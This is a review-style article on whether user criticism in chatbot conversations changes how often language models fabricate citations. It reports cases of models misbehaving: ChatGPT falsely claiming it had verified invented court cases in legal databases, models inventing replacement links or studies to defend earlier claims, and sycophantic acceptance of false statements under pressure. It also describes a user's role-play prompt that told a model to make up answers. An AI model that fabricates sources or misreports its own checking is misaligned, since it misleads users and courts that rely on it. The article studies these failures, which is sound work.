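# Effects of Conversational Context on Fabricated Citations in Language Models

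## What counts as a fabricated citation and how the rate is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting which piece of text should come next. They can produce bibliographic references the same way, so a reference can look real, with surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers, but match no existing work. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counted more than 1,000 court filings with such references, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 147,000 such references entered four large collections of scientific papers in 2025.

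Much of the research on this problem sends a model one request and checks the references in the reply. But people using chatbots ask, object and ask again, and the model reads the whole conversation before it answers. Does the earlier part of a conversation, particularly a user's criticism of an answer, change how often false references appear?

In an invented example, a user asks whether short naps help older people remember things, and the model replies that a twenty-minute nap improves recall by 15%. The user says the figure sounds made up, but the model repeats it. When the user asks which studies show this, the model cites a 2017 article that does not exist, giving two authors, a real sleep journal, a volume and a page range.

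This conversation has three turns, each made up of one user message and the model's reply. The remark that the figure sounds made up is a challenge, which is a message that criticises or doubts an earlier answer. The request for studies is a source request, which asks for citations with or without criticism. The challenge may not have caused the false article, because the model might have produced the same one if the user had asked for studies straight away. If no study ever found an improvement of 15%, an honest answer would have included no reference.

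### Where the line falls

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. The definition can be hard to apply because false references often consist of true parts. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when asked for papers on a marketing technique, gave a correctly formatted reference to a 2010 article that does not exist. Some of the authors' names, the opening words of the title and the name of the journal came from different real publications.

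In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) sets a rule for citations that mix real and false details. A real work cited with the wrong year or journal counts as real, because the reference still identifies it. A real title with another work's authors counts as fabricated, because no work matches that combination. One can object that a reader with the right title will find the paper anyway, and Naboulsi concedes that this part of the scheme is the most open to being called arbitrary.

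Citing a real work that does not support the claim is a different fault from fabrication. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe a model that cited a real paper about a set of test questions and said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. They score the two faults separately. On research questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode failed on the reference in 28.1% of claims and on the content in 73.8%. A rate of "hallucinated citations" that combines the two is therefore a poor measure of fabrication.

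Lawyers need finer distinctions between errors. Liu and colleagues list five: a case that does not exist, a case name with the volume and page number of another case, a wrong page within the right case, an altered quotation, and a real case cited for something the court never held. The first two are fabricated citations as defined here, and the other three are errors about real works.

A citation is unverifiable when the checking method can neither confirm it nor rule it out, as with a court opinion that no free database holds or an article behind a paywall.

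The choice of definition can change the measured rate several-fold. In a drafting test in *Paper Pilot* (2026), 34 of the 135 distinct citations from GPT-5.2 were fabricated. Seven of these had an identifier that did not exist, and the other 27 had a real identifier with invented authors or dates. The rate is 25% if those 27 count as fabricated and 5% otherwise. Of the 100 references that Niimi checked, 17 matched no known work, 68 matched one but had some details wrong, and 15 were entirely correct. In *HALLMARK* (2026), Kim, Brendel and Reizinger built a test for automatic citation checkers. They report that scientific conferences and journals have not agreed on a definition, and that changing the definition changes which checker performs best.

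### How researchers check a citation

The usual way to check a citation is to search for its title in a bibliographic index such as Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers of scholarly publications; OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research; or PubMed, which covers biomedicine. A program compares the generated title with the nearest record and accepts a match if their similarity is above some threshold.

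A scoring threshold can accept false references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and confirms a citation that scores 80 or more. A reference with the right title, the right year and entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes, although it can count as a fabrication under Naboulsi's rule.

Indexes also miss real works. Naser had a model with web search recheck 75 citations that the index search had classed as hallucinated, and 8 were real. Zhao and colleagues found that unmatched references often cited non-academic sources or had titles that their software had misread. Handling both problems reduced the unmatched share of references in published papers from 4.9% to 1.54%, before a final search in Google Scholar. Some references remained unmatched even in papers that predate ChatGPT, so the team treats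 the pre-ChatGPT rate as ordinary error and counts only the excess over it.

Academic indexes don't help with American case law, so researchers use CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. CourtListener also has gaps. In Liu and colleagues' test material, CourtListener lookups returned nothing for 132 correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models they tried as a checker, flagged 65.9% of these as false. If a case is missing from CourtListener, Naboulsi records it as unverifiable.

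Web addresses require a different test. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, look up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that a link once worked, and they class links without one as invented. The test therefore misclassifies dead links to real pages that the archive never saved.

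Many recent studies add a language model with web search as a judge. Naboulsi's index search agreed with hand-made labels on only 46% of a sample of 50 citations, and adding the judge raised agreement to 96%. However, 88% of the sample was real, so labelling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the full procedure reached 72%, against 55% for labelling every citation real. It mislabelled real citations as fabricated more often than the reverse. Hand-checking upheld 43 of 45 citations that the judge had reclassified as real, but only 48 of 60 that it had called fabricated. Partway through the run, the share of citations the judge called fabricated also rose from 37% to 49%, though the mix of material had not changed, and Naboulsi could not establish why.

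Other model-based checkers have the same weakness. The models that Kim and colleagues tested without any database wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of real references. Models with database access still made this mistake, because they tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. The error was most common for recent publications. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Human review catches some of these mistakes. In a Columbia University audit of published papers, experts upheld 85.8% of 400 automatic flags, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026).

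Researchers can still use an imperfect checker to compare fabrication rates in two kinds of conversation if it errs equally often in both. But if users' challenges push a model towards newer or more obscure works, the checker will wrongly reject more of its real references, and the challenges will seem to cause more fabrication than they do.

### Two rates, and why they can disagree

The citation-level rate is the share of all citations that are fabricated. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one fabricated citation. Suppose that each citation is false with probability *p*, independently of the others. An answer with *n* citations then contains at least one false citation with probability

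1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each citation independently has a probability *p* = 0.4 of being fabricated, an answer with one citation contains a fabrication 40% of the time. An answer with three citations contains at least one fabrication 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). The citation-level rate is 40% in both cases.

So if a challenge makes the model cite more, the answer-level rate will rise even if each reference is as reliable as before, and it can rise even if the references become more reliable. If the challenge cut the probability that each reference is fabricated, *p*, from 0.4 to 0.3 but raised the number of citations from one to three, the answer-level rate would rise from 40% to 66%. To keep the rate at 40%, *p* would have to fall to about 0.16.

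Citation errors within an answer are not independent, because an obscure topic tends to make all the references less reliable. In the extreme case, where an answer's citations are either all false or all real, an answer with three citations is no more likely to contain a fabrication than an answer with one. If errors are positively related, the chance that a three-citation answer contains at least one fabrication therefore lies between 40%, the rate for a single citation, and 78%, the rate if errors were independent. The number of citations per answer also varies in practice. When Naboulsi added a request for at least two academic citations to a question, the average rose from 0.87 to 1.48.

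Which rate to use depends on the purpose. A lawyer who must check every reference before filing cares about the answer-level rate, while someone who wants to know whether a challenge makes a given citation more likely to be fabricated needs the citation-level rate. A study that reports only one rate, without the number of citations per answer, leaves the effect of a challenge ambiguous.

Abstention complicates both. A model abstains when it responds with "I don't know" or "I have no source" instead of giving a source. Naboulsi counts such a response as free of fabrication, which is reasonable, but a model can then reach a low answer-level rate by abstaining often.

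### Current rates without web search

Most of the relevant experiments are closed-book, meaning the model answers without web search or any database. In the widest recent one, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference in full. They searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for every title the models gave and reviewed possible matches by hand. They counted a response as fabricated if this search found no paper with a matching title.

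Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a fabricated reference. Among the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Individual models ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Claude Opus 4.8's rate is low in large part because it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Each response was meant to supply a single reference, so the citation-level and answer-level rates differ here only because of refusals.

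The 35.3% figure is lenient because the team did not count a real title with wrong authors as fabricated. When a response named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time, and the wrong lists usually had the correct first author but invented co-authors. The test was also severe, because the prompts asked for complete details even though a suitable real paper may not have existed for 50 of the 69 passages. In those 50, the removed reference was itself a fabrication that the team had found in print.

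Naser tested ten models in four academic fields and found citation-level fabrication rates from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). Fan and colleagues checked claims that Claude Opus 4.5 made in response to research questions and found reference failures in 38.6% of them, or 7.0% when the model had web search. Rates have not fallen steadily across model generations. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks and found false case citation rates of about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Zhao and colleagues report that experiments from 2023 to 2025 produced rates from 19.9% to 91.4%, but those figures are now out of date.

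The newest models can invent far fewer citations. In *NitiBench+* (November 2026), a test on Thai law, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of statutes from memory and invented none. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Two weaker models in the same test invented 11% and 15%. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, describes a similar result for academic sources in a retest of 20 models.

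These results are compatible with the 35.3% because both the material and the models differ. A statute book is a closed list that legal texts repeat often, while the biomedical literature is vast and most of its papers are obscure. A present-day rate should therefore be reported with the model and the kind of material. In experiments on challenges, if a model invents only one reference in several thousand, a reduction is almost impossible to detect, and detecting even a doubling would take a very large sample.

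### What the model reads, and what a fair test holds fixed

Conversational context is everything the model receives before it replies. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the company or developer that runs the chatbot), the user's earlier messages, the model's earlier answers and the current request. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model received the entire dialogue again at every turn.

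Each part of the conversation can vary. The system prompt may allow the model to abstain or require it to cite sources. The user may have been friendly, neutral or critical, over two turns or twenty. An earlier answer may already contain a false claim or a false reference, which can lead to snowballing, where a model makes further false statements to stay consistent with an earlier one. The user may now request one source or ten.

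A challenge might also lead to fabrication through sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want even when it is inaccurate. When a user doubts a claim and asks for studies, the model might invent some to satisfy the request. In the retest reported by UA.News, newer models approved of users' preferences more often than older ones did, so sycophancy may not decline along with fabrication.

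Training may matter too. A base model has learned only to predict text. Later training on example answers, preferences or rewards, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Comparing the two on the rates above requires care, because base models seldom cite. In Naboulsi's study, the base version of OLMo-2, an open model, gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers and the finished assistant in 76.3%. A low answer-level rate for the base version therefore partly reflects how rarely it cites.

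To isolate the effect of a challenge, an experimenter has to word the final request identically in every condition. If one group of users writes "That is wrong, give me three studies" and another writes "Thanks", the first group will receive more false references, but it is also the only group that asked for references. Naser found no recognisable citation in 3,030 answers to questions that did not request one. The experimenter would therefore be measuring the effect of the source request and attributing it to the criticism.

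A better design is to run the nap conversation twice, with the same opening question, the same answer about the 15%, and the same final request for, say, two studies. In the middle, one user says that the figure sounds made up, and the other makes a neutral remark of about the same length, which keeps the number of turns and the amount of text equal. The experimenter must also decide who writes the model's reply to that middle message. If the model writes it freely, it may retract the figure in one version and defend it in the other, and the measured effect includes that difference. If the experimenter supplies the same reply in both, the test isolates the effect of the user's words, but the model might never have had that conversation on its own.

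## Cases from real conversations

Recorded conversations are unscripted, so they show what a model does when a person doubts its sources during an ordinary task.

A model can respond to such doubt by insisting that the source exists, replacing it with another that may also be false, apologising, or withdrawing either the source or the claim it was meant to support. An apology leaves open whether the source is real, so it can accompany any of the other three responses. The conversations in the next four parts date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since replaced the models involved, so these cases are a poor guide to current systems.

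### Insisting: Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca (*Mata v. Avianca*), saying a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers responded with a filing that cited several court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, later testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." Judge Castel imposed sanctions on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm in June 2023.

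Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, a law firm's account of the affair, reports that Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, what ChatGPT's source was, and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real. Newser's *Lawyer Greatly Regrets Using ChatGPT for Legal Research* reports that ChatGPT also claimed to have double-checked and to have found *Varghese* in LexisNexis and Westlaw, two commercial legal databases. ChatGPT had no access to either database at the time, so it had not checked them. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and Castel found that its volume and page number belonged to a different case.

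Schwartz's questions challenged ChatGPT only mildly, because they gave it no evidence that anything was wrong. It is also unclear when he asked them. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces the court's finding that he gave conflicting accounts of asking whether *Varghese* was real. In any case, ChatGPT produced the false decisions before he asked whether they were real, so his questions cannot explain why it invented them.

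A request for the text of a false source can lead to more false citations. In April the court ordered the lawyers to produce copies of the decisions. The software developer Willison goes through the filings in order in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* and shows that the lawyers filed excerpts written by ChatGPT. The *Varghese* text cites other decisions, and Castel lists six that do not exist as cited. Four match no decision, and the other two give the names of real decisions with the wrong volume and page numbers. Criticism need not have played any part, since judicial opinions are full of citations and a model that imitates one will produce citations too.

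### Replacing one source with another

WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much of the earlier conversation a model needs to see, prints the user's side of one. The user pasted in a text and asked for in-text citations and references. The user then wrote that "the second one is not working", and began the following message with "This reference is also not good."

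The word "also" suggests that ChatGPT had offered a replacement and that the user rejected it too, but Huang and colleagues do not print ChatGPT's replies. A reference that is "not working" may have a dead link, and one that is "not good" may be a real work on the wrong subject. The exchange therefore shows that the user was repeatedly dissatisfied, but not that either reference was fabricated. The task did carry a risk of fabrication, because ChatGPT had to supply sources for statements that were already written and may have had no source.

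In a WildChat conversation from April 2023, a user asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, for the address of the page with drivers for an Acer laptop. The address led to a "cannot be found" message. When the user reported this, the model apologised and offered what it called the correct link, which differed only in the product number and also failed. The user then asked for the page on Acer's Japanese site. The third address kept the second product number but changed the country and language, and it failed too. The conversation appears in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a Radboud University master's thesis on how users hold chatbots to account for errors.

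All three links had Acer's real domain name and a plausible path. The model seems to have learned the general form of an Acer support address but not the right address, and it produced another variation after each complaint. When the user finally complained that a robot was supposed to make life easier, the model offered no fourth link. It apologised and suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link.

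### Apologising and "performative accountability"

Erdal uses such replies to develop the idea of performative accountability. When people hold one another to account for a mistake, they expect an apology, an explanation and a correction, and they assume that the other person can say what went wrong. A chatbot can produce text that meets these expectations. But its explanation is no more reliable than the original error, because the model has no record of why it wrote its earlier answer and can only reread the conversation and produce a plausible account. ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked *Varghese* fits this description, although Erdal does not analyse that case.

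A model may apologise for an error and still repeat it. In May 2023, a user asked GPT-3.5 about ancient Greek texts, and it quoted a passage on olive crowns for Olympic victors, which it attributed to a numbered section of Pausanias's *Description of Greece*. The user followed the link and found a description of temple sculptures. When the user reported that the line was missing, the model apologised, gave the same address as the correct one, and repeated the quotation at greater length. The user then asked for the full text of the section, and the model produced a still longer version of the false passage. Pausanias's book and the section both exist, so this is a false quotation from a real work and not a fabricated citation.

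In another conversation, whether the model apologised depended on how the user worded each message. A user asked GPT-3.5 about *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a real Canadian case in which a lucid patient won the right to have her respirator disconnected. The user objected twice to the model's description. Each time the model apologised and told the user "you are correct", then gave another false description. It first said that Nancy B. was in a persistent vegetative state and then that she was in a coma, even though the user had just explained that she had made the decision herself. The model described her correctly only after the user pasted in 175 words of accurate information.

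A later paragraph again contained a false detail, that her parents had opposed her decision. This time the user asked for a version without the family. The model removed the detail without apologising, whereas it had apologised when the user openly corrected the earlier error. Erdal takes the difference as evidence that the model's displays of accountability mirror the user's.

A model that mirrors its user can still reject an accusation. A user who had caught GPT-4 giving the wrong catalogue number for an asteroid asked whether it had hallucinated. The model apologised for the mistake but denied hallucinating, and blamed "an error in the information provided". When the user asked where that information came from, the model answered that there was no specific external source, which undercut its explanation. Performative accountability describes this behaviour well, but it does not predict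 which explanation a model will give. Neither that concept nor the transcripts can settle whether anything inside the model distinguishes a remembered source from an invented one.

### Withdrawing the source or the claim

The clearest withdrawal among Erdal's six published cases comes from an unusual conversation. In June 2023, a user who wanted to get round the restrictions on an iPad told GPT-3.5 to play an uncensored character that "must make up answers if it doesn't know them". The model supplied several web addresses for downloading software, and two more when the user reported that the first ones did not work. When the user then asked, "Are these fake websites you made?", the model answered that they were fake and apologised for misleading the user.

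The difference between the two messages may matter. A model told that a link has failed can offer another one, whereas a model asked directly whether it made something up can say yes. But in *Mata*, the model responded to a similar direct question by insisting that the cases were real. The iPad user had also ordered the model to make things up, which could explain both the false links and the ready confession. The confession was accurate about the links, but it does not show that the model had knowingly deceived anyone.

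Withdrawal can also mean giving up a claim about the evidence. In 2024 a user asked Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest model, whether the quality of ready-made clothing had declined. The model answered that "many studies" indicated it had. The user asked it to name them. Half of the works it listed did not exist, and as far as the user could tell, only one contained what the model attributed to it. The model could have admitted that it had no studies in mind, but it supplied a list that made its earlier statement look justified, which is consistent with snowballing.

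The user asked for sources without challenging the model's answer. Another user asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, the same question and then asked for studies. It warned that it might give inaccurate information, listed general areas of research, and described one study whose details it said it could not recall. This response was close to abstention. The stronger model may have been more cautious, but it also had no earlier claim to defend, because its first answer gave arguments on both sides without claiming that any studies existed. These two conversations are not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

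### Newer models

The evidence is less direct for models from 2025 and 2026. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate new replies to the users' messages in WildChat conversations. In one, a user wanted to draw a chart in an Android app, and the model wrote code that loaded parts of a charting library from locations that do not exist. The user objected that this was "actually not right" and supplied a correct example. GPT-5.2 agreed and adopted the function names from the example, but kept the invented locations. When the team hid the model's earlier replies, it gave the correct locations.

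Invented code locations resemble fabricated citations because both point precisely to something that does not exist. The exchange shows that a 2025 model can acknowledge a correction and still keep part of the error. However, the user had not pointed out the false locations, so the model's failure to notice them is less serious than repeating an error the user had just identified.

In a second example, a user gave GPT-5.2 a link to an economics paper by Mian and Sufi on an American scheme that paid people to scrap old cars, and asked for a summary. The model attributed the paper to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who had written a different paper. When its earlier replies were hidden, it named no authors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong names came from sources the model had used in its first answer. If the earlier conversation did cause the error, it did so without the user having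 challenged anything.

In the third piece of evidence, corrections came from a program instead of a critical user. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that checks web addresses and flags those that appear never to have existed. In preliminary tests, GPT-5-nano, a small model, called the tool and then proposed the flagged addresses again. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained. In its final answers, 7.5% of the addresses were not live, compared with 0.6% for the larger GPT-5.1 using the same tool. Whether a model replaces a false source with a real one after a correction therefore depends partly on the model, at least when it can search the web and the correction identifies the bad address.

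### Why these cases give neither a rate nor a cause

Each of these cases shows that a behaviour can occur, but not how common it is, because people noticed and preserved the cases for reasons connected with the outcome. If Schwartz had learned from ChatGPT that *Varghese* was fake, he would presumably have left it out of the filing, and no court would have recorded the exchange.

Erdal's collection has a similar limit. He began with 990,372 conversations and narrowed them to 97,729 that were in English, contained at least six messages (three from the user and three replies) and met two other conditions. He found 24 in which a user pursued an error over several messages, 19 of them by searching for two consecutive replies that each contained an apology near the start. This search favours conversations with apologies and will miss many in which the model insisted without apologising. The collection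 also leaves out users who never noticed a false source or who noticed and left. Dividing 24 by 97,729 would therefore not give a useful frequency. Erdal's aim was to describe how users respond to errors, and the selection suits that purpose.

The cases also can't show that a user's objections cause fabrication, because none has a matching conversation in which the user did not object. In the laptop conversation, each report of a broken link was also an implicit request for another. Suppose the model did not know the right address, and any address it gave had a 90% chance of being false, whatever the user's tone. Three false addresses in a row would then appear in about 73% of such conversations (0.9³ = 0.729), even if criticism had no effect.

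The *Nancy B.* user came close to running the missing comparison by accident. Before the conversation with the two objections, the user had asked GPT-3.5 about the case in a separate chat. The model described a woman sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, received the same story, and opened a new chat less than a minute later. There, the model described Nancy B. as a 17-year-old with cancer whose parents refused blood transfusions. The false story had changed before the user criticised anything, so the objections may not have caused the further changes that followed them.

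## Experiments in which the user challenges an answer

No known experiment has varied a user's criticism and then counted fabricated citations, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

Two kinds of study come close to measuring how a user's challenge affects fabricated citations. Researchers who count fabricated citations often score the reply to a single message, as Rao and colleagues did. Researchers who study pressure from users may follow a conversation for many turns, but they record whether the model changes its answer or accepts a false claim, not which sources it cites. The results on pressure are still relevant because a model that gives up a correct fact when challenged may also invent a reference. But that is an inference from one kind of error to another, and a model can give in to a user without citing anything.

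### Repeating a false claim and arguing for it

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona put 100 false statements to seven models in a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*. Most altered a well-known fact. Some were absurd ("Cheese is green") and others sounded plausible, such as the claim that coffee stunts growth. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the procedure. In the repetition experiment, a program sent the model the same false statement 50 times in one conversation, each time with all the earlier messages. In the argument experiment, 33 prompts escalated from mild disagreement to insults and repeated the false statement at intervals. Annotators who did not know which model had written a reply judged whether it affirmed the falsehood.

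The team also took replies in which a model had affirmed a falsehood and pasted them into a new conversation with the same model, to see whether it would correct them. Hedrih, Inc. Russia and Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* give these results for repetition and correction:

| Model | Replies affirming the falsehood under repetition | Own false replies corrected in a new conversation |
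|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.3% | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | all |
| Llama-3-70B | below 1.5% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | all |
| GPT-4o | below 1% | all |
| GPT-4o-mini | below 1% | all |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.08% | none of 4 |

GPT-3.5 became less reliable as conversations went on. It affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. In 34 of its 100 conversations, it alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, according to Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident*. A test with only one challenge would have missed most of this. However, each repetition also made the conversation longer, so length alone may explain part of the change.

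Inc. Russia reports that GPT-3.5 affirmed falsehoods less often when the user argued than when the user simply repeated them (2.6% versus 12.3%), while DeepSeek-R1 affirmed them more often (22.2% versus 1%). GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini affirmed falsehoods in only 0.1% of replies. GPT-3.5's rate may have fallen because the false statement appeared less often in the 33 arguing prompts than in the 50 straight repetitions. DeepSeek-R1's rise is also doubtful. Kelley, in the university's own account, *Study*, attributes it mostly to sarcastic replies that nobody could interpret reliably, and ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) adds that the annotators agreed least about this model.

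Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, found that models also differed when users corrected them in conversations about maths, and that each was unreliable in its own way. If challenges raise fabrication in some models and lower it in others, the average across models could show no effect.

Obscure statements made up 18% of the Arizona prompts and 23.4% of the affirmed falsehoods, so models accepted them about 1.4 times as often as the others. This matters for citations because most published papers are obscure. Even the obscure statements were probably easier than many requests for sources. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, was only 27.32% under sustained misleading persuasion. How firmly a model defends well-known facts is therefore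 a poor guide to how it responds when a user challenges it about an obscure paper.

If a reply rejected the false statement but added another significant falsehood, the annotators counted it as affirming the original one. A reply that defended the truth with an invented study would be counted this way if the annotators noticed the invention. The Arizona rates may therefore include some replies with fabricated sources, but the number can't be determined from them.

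All seven models are old. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, and GPT-3.5, which gave in most often to repeated challenges, dates from 2022.

### Asking about scenes that do not exist

Users can also apply pressure by treating a false claim as true. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 popular films. In a preliminary experiment, the user checked that the model knew a film, asked for the model's favourite character and scene, and then asked, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" The user then sent another message insisting on a scene with an explicit reference.

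Only 11.6% of the films mention Hitler, according to their scripts and subtitles. On average, 12 model versions confirmed a reference to him in 40.9% of the films after the first question, and in 53.3% after at least one of the two messages. GPT-5's rate rose from 46.1% to 67.9%, and only about 15% of the films in which it confirmed a reference contained one. Some models also made up dialogue. For the Hindi film *Rockstar*, Grok 4 invented a line about Hitler being failed in painting. Hitler did fail an art school's entrance exams, but the film never mentions him. Fabricated citations often mix true and false details in the same way.

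The increase after the second message is hard to interpret. The researchers counted a film if the model gave in at either point, so the rate could not fall, and a model might have changed its answer if the user had simply asked again. Some increases were still large, such as GPT-4o's rise from 14.6% to 49.0% when the invented scene involved a time machine.

Claude Opus 4 resisted far better, confirming a Hitler scene in only 9.2% of films. But it also confirmed one in only about 30% of the films that do mention Hitler, compared with 89% for GPT-5. Part of its resistance was a general tendency not to confirm such scenes. A model with the same tendency might withdraw real sources along with false ones when a user challenges them.

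For the main test, called HAUNT, Dutta and colleagues had five chatbots write two true and two false statements about each film. Each chatbot then judged which statements were true, without seeing the labels it had given them. Finally, a user told the chatbot that the scenes in the two false statements were personal favourites. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted 64.6% of these scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.7%, GPT-5 13.3% and Grok 4 11.2%. Claude Opus 4 accepted very few. Results for 1,000 novels were similar.

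Ignorance can't explain most of these failures. When Gemini gave a definite verdict on its own statements, it matched its original labels 94.3% of the time. Yet when the user named an invented scene from the film *3 Idiots*, Gemini called this "a fantastic choice" and explained why the scene was so satisfying. The labels came from the models, so some of the supposedly false scenes may have been real, but probably too few to account for the failures. HAUNT is therefore good evidence that a model can agree with a claim it would reject if asked directly, as one would expect from sycophancy.

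The user in these conversations was friendly, though, and did not criticise anything. In the main test the user also supplied the false detail, whereas a model that fabricates a citation has to invent the details itself. The Hitler question is more like a request for sources in that respect, and GPT-5 did worse on it than on the specific false scenes. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a vague question about something that may not exist can lead a model to invent more than a detailed falsehood would.

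The team also tried the method on the 162 most-cited research papers, the part of the study most relevant to citations. The models maintained their answers. However, these are among the best-known papers in science, and the test concerned false claims about real papers. The results don't show what a model would do if a user insisted that some little-known study must exist.

### How much of the effect needs a speaker?

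A model that abandons a correct answer after other people contradict it may be deferring to them. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this explanation in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by removing the speakers.

In one experiment, six small open models answered multiple-choice questions from seven collections. After each answer, the researchers inserted six lines that all asserted whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely, then asked again. In one condition, the lines read only "The answer is B", with no speaker identified. In others, the same answer came from numbered people, named people chatting, or a panel of expert professors. Two control conditions included no asserted answer.

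| Text before the second answer | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer, numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, named people chatting | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer, panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity thus occurred even without people to conform to. Attributing the six lines to an expert panel added 12.9 percentage points, and attributing them to numbered people added nothing. Rewording the lines made almost no difference, but when the lines named an option that did not exist, only 15.2% of correct answers changed. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat the inserted text as evidence about the question. A separate test on two of the models supports this reading, since labelling the lines an "unrelated random string" produced far fewer changes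 than labelling them a retrieved reference (52.0% against 98.9%).

The speaker may matter more when the user is the one arguing. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared several earlier conversations that all ended with the same final prompt. Models gave a particular wrong answer in 9.9% of cases with a clean context, 27.7% when the context had mentioned that answer neutrally, and 41.2% when the user had pushed for it. More than half of the rise therefore occurred with a neutral mention alone, and pressure from the user added 13.5 points. This is compatible with Hu and Qu's result, because they studied third parties and did not test a user who argues. Their six repeated lines may also have left less room for the speaker to increase the effect.

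Both studies suggest controls for an experiment on citations. Suppose the user in the nap conversation writes, "That's wrong, the improvement is 5%." This message contains both a criticism and a new figure, so if the model then cites different studies, the new figure may be the cause. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can use a challenge that offers no rival figure, such as "That figure sounds made up," or add a condition in which the user mentions 5% without criticising anything.

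The neutral reminders nearly doubled the share of correct answers that changed, even though they contained no claim about the question. Users in the comparison group should therefore send a neutral message in place of the challenge.

Free-form answers may be even less stable. When Hu and Qu hid the answer options from two models, the models changed about 49% of their correct answers after a plain request to check and 75.4% after the speaker-free assertion. References are also free-form, so a model might replace many of them when politely asked to check, even if the user doesn't criticize them. These models are far smaller than the leading chatbots, where the effect may differ in size. Within one family of models, however, the larger versions were more susceptible.

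### Why giving way need not mean inventing a source

Sycophancy is the most familiar explanation for why a challenge might cause fabrication, but it could also reduce fabrication, depending on what the user seems to want. A user who asks for proof seems to want references, so the agreeable response is to supply some. If the user instead says that a figure sounds made up, they may want the model to admit it, and the agreeable response is to withdraw the figure without citing anything.

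Hu and Qu asked the models to justify the wrong answers they had switched to, and sorted 3,578 justifications with the help of another model. When the inserted text named no speaker, 95.0% of the justifications gave reasons drawn from the question itself. In 2.9%, the model appealed to other people or to a consensus, although the prompt had mentioned neither. Only 1.4% acknowledged that the model had reconsidered. Unsupported appeals to people were more common when the inserted text named speakers, at 12.1% for numbered people and 22.5% for experts.

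An appeal to people who were never there resembles a fabricated citation because the model claims support that does not exist, but the appeal names no work that a reader could look up. The models were asked for reasons, and asking for sources might have produced many more invented ones. The classification is only roughly reliable, because the model that classified the examples agreed moderately well with a human who recoded 60 of them.

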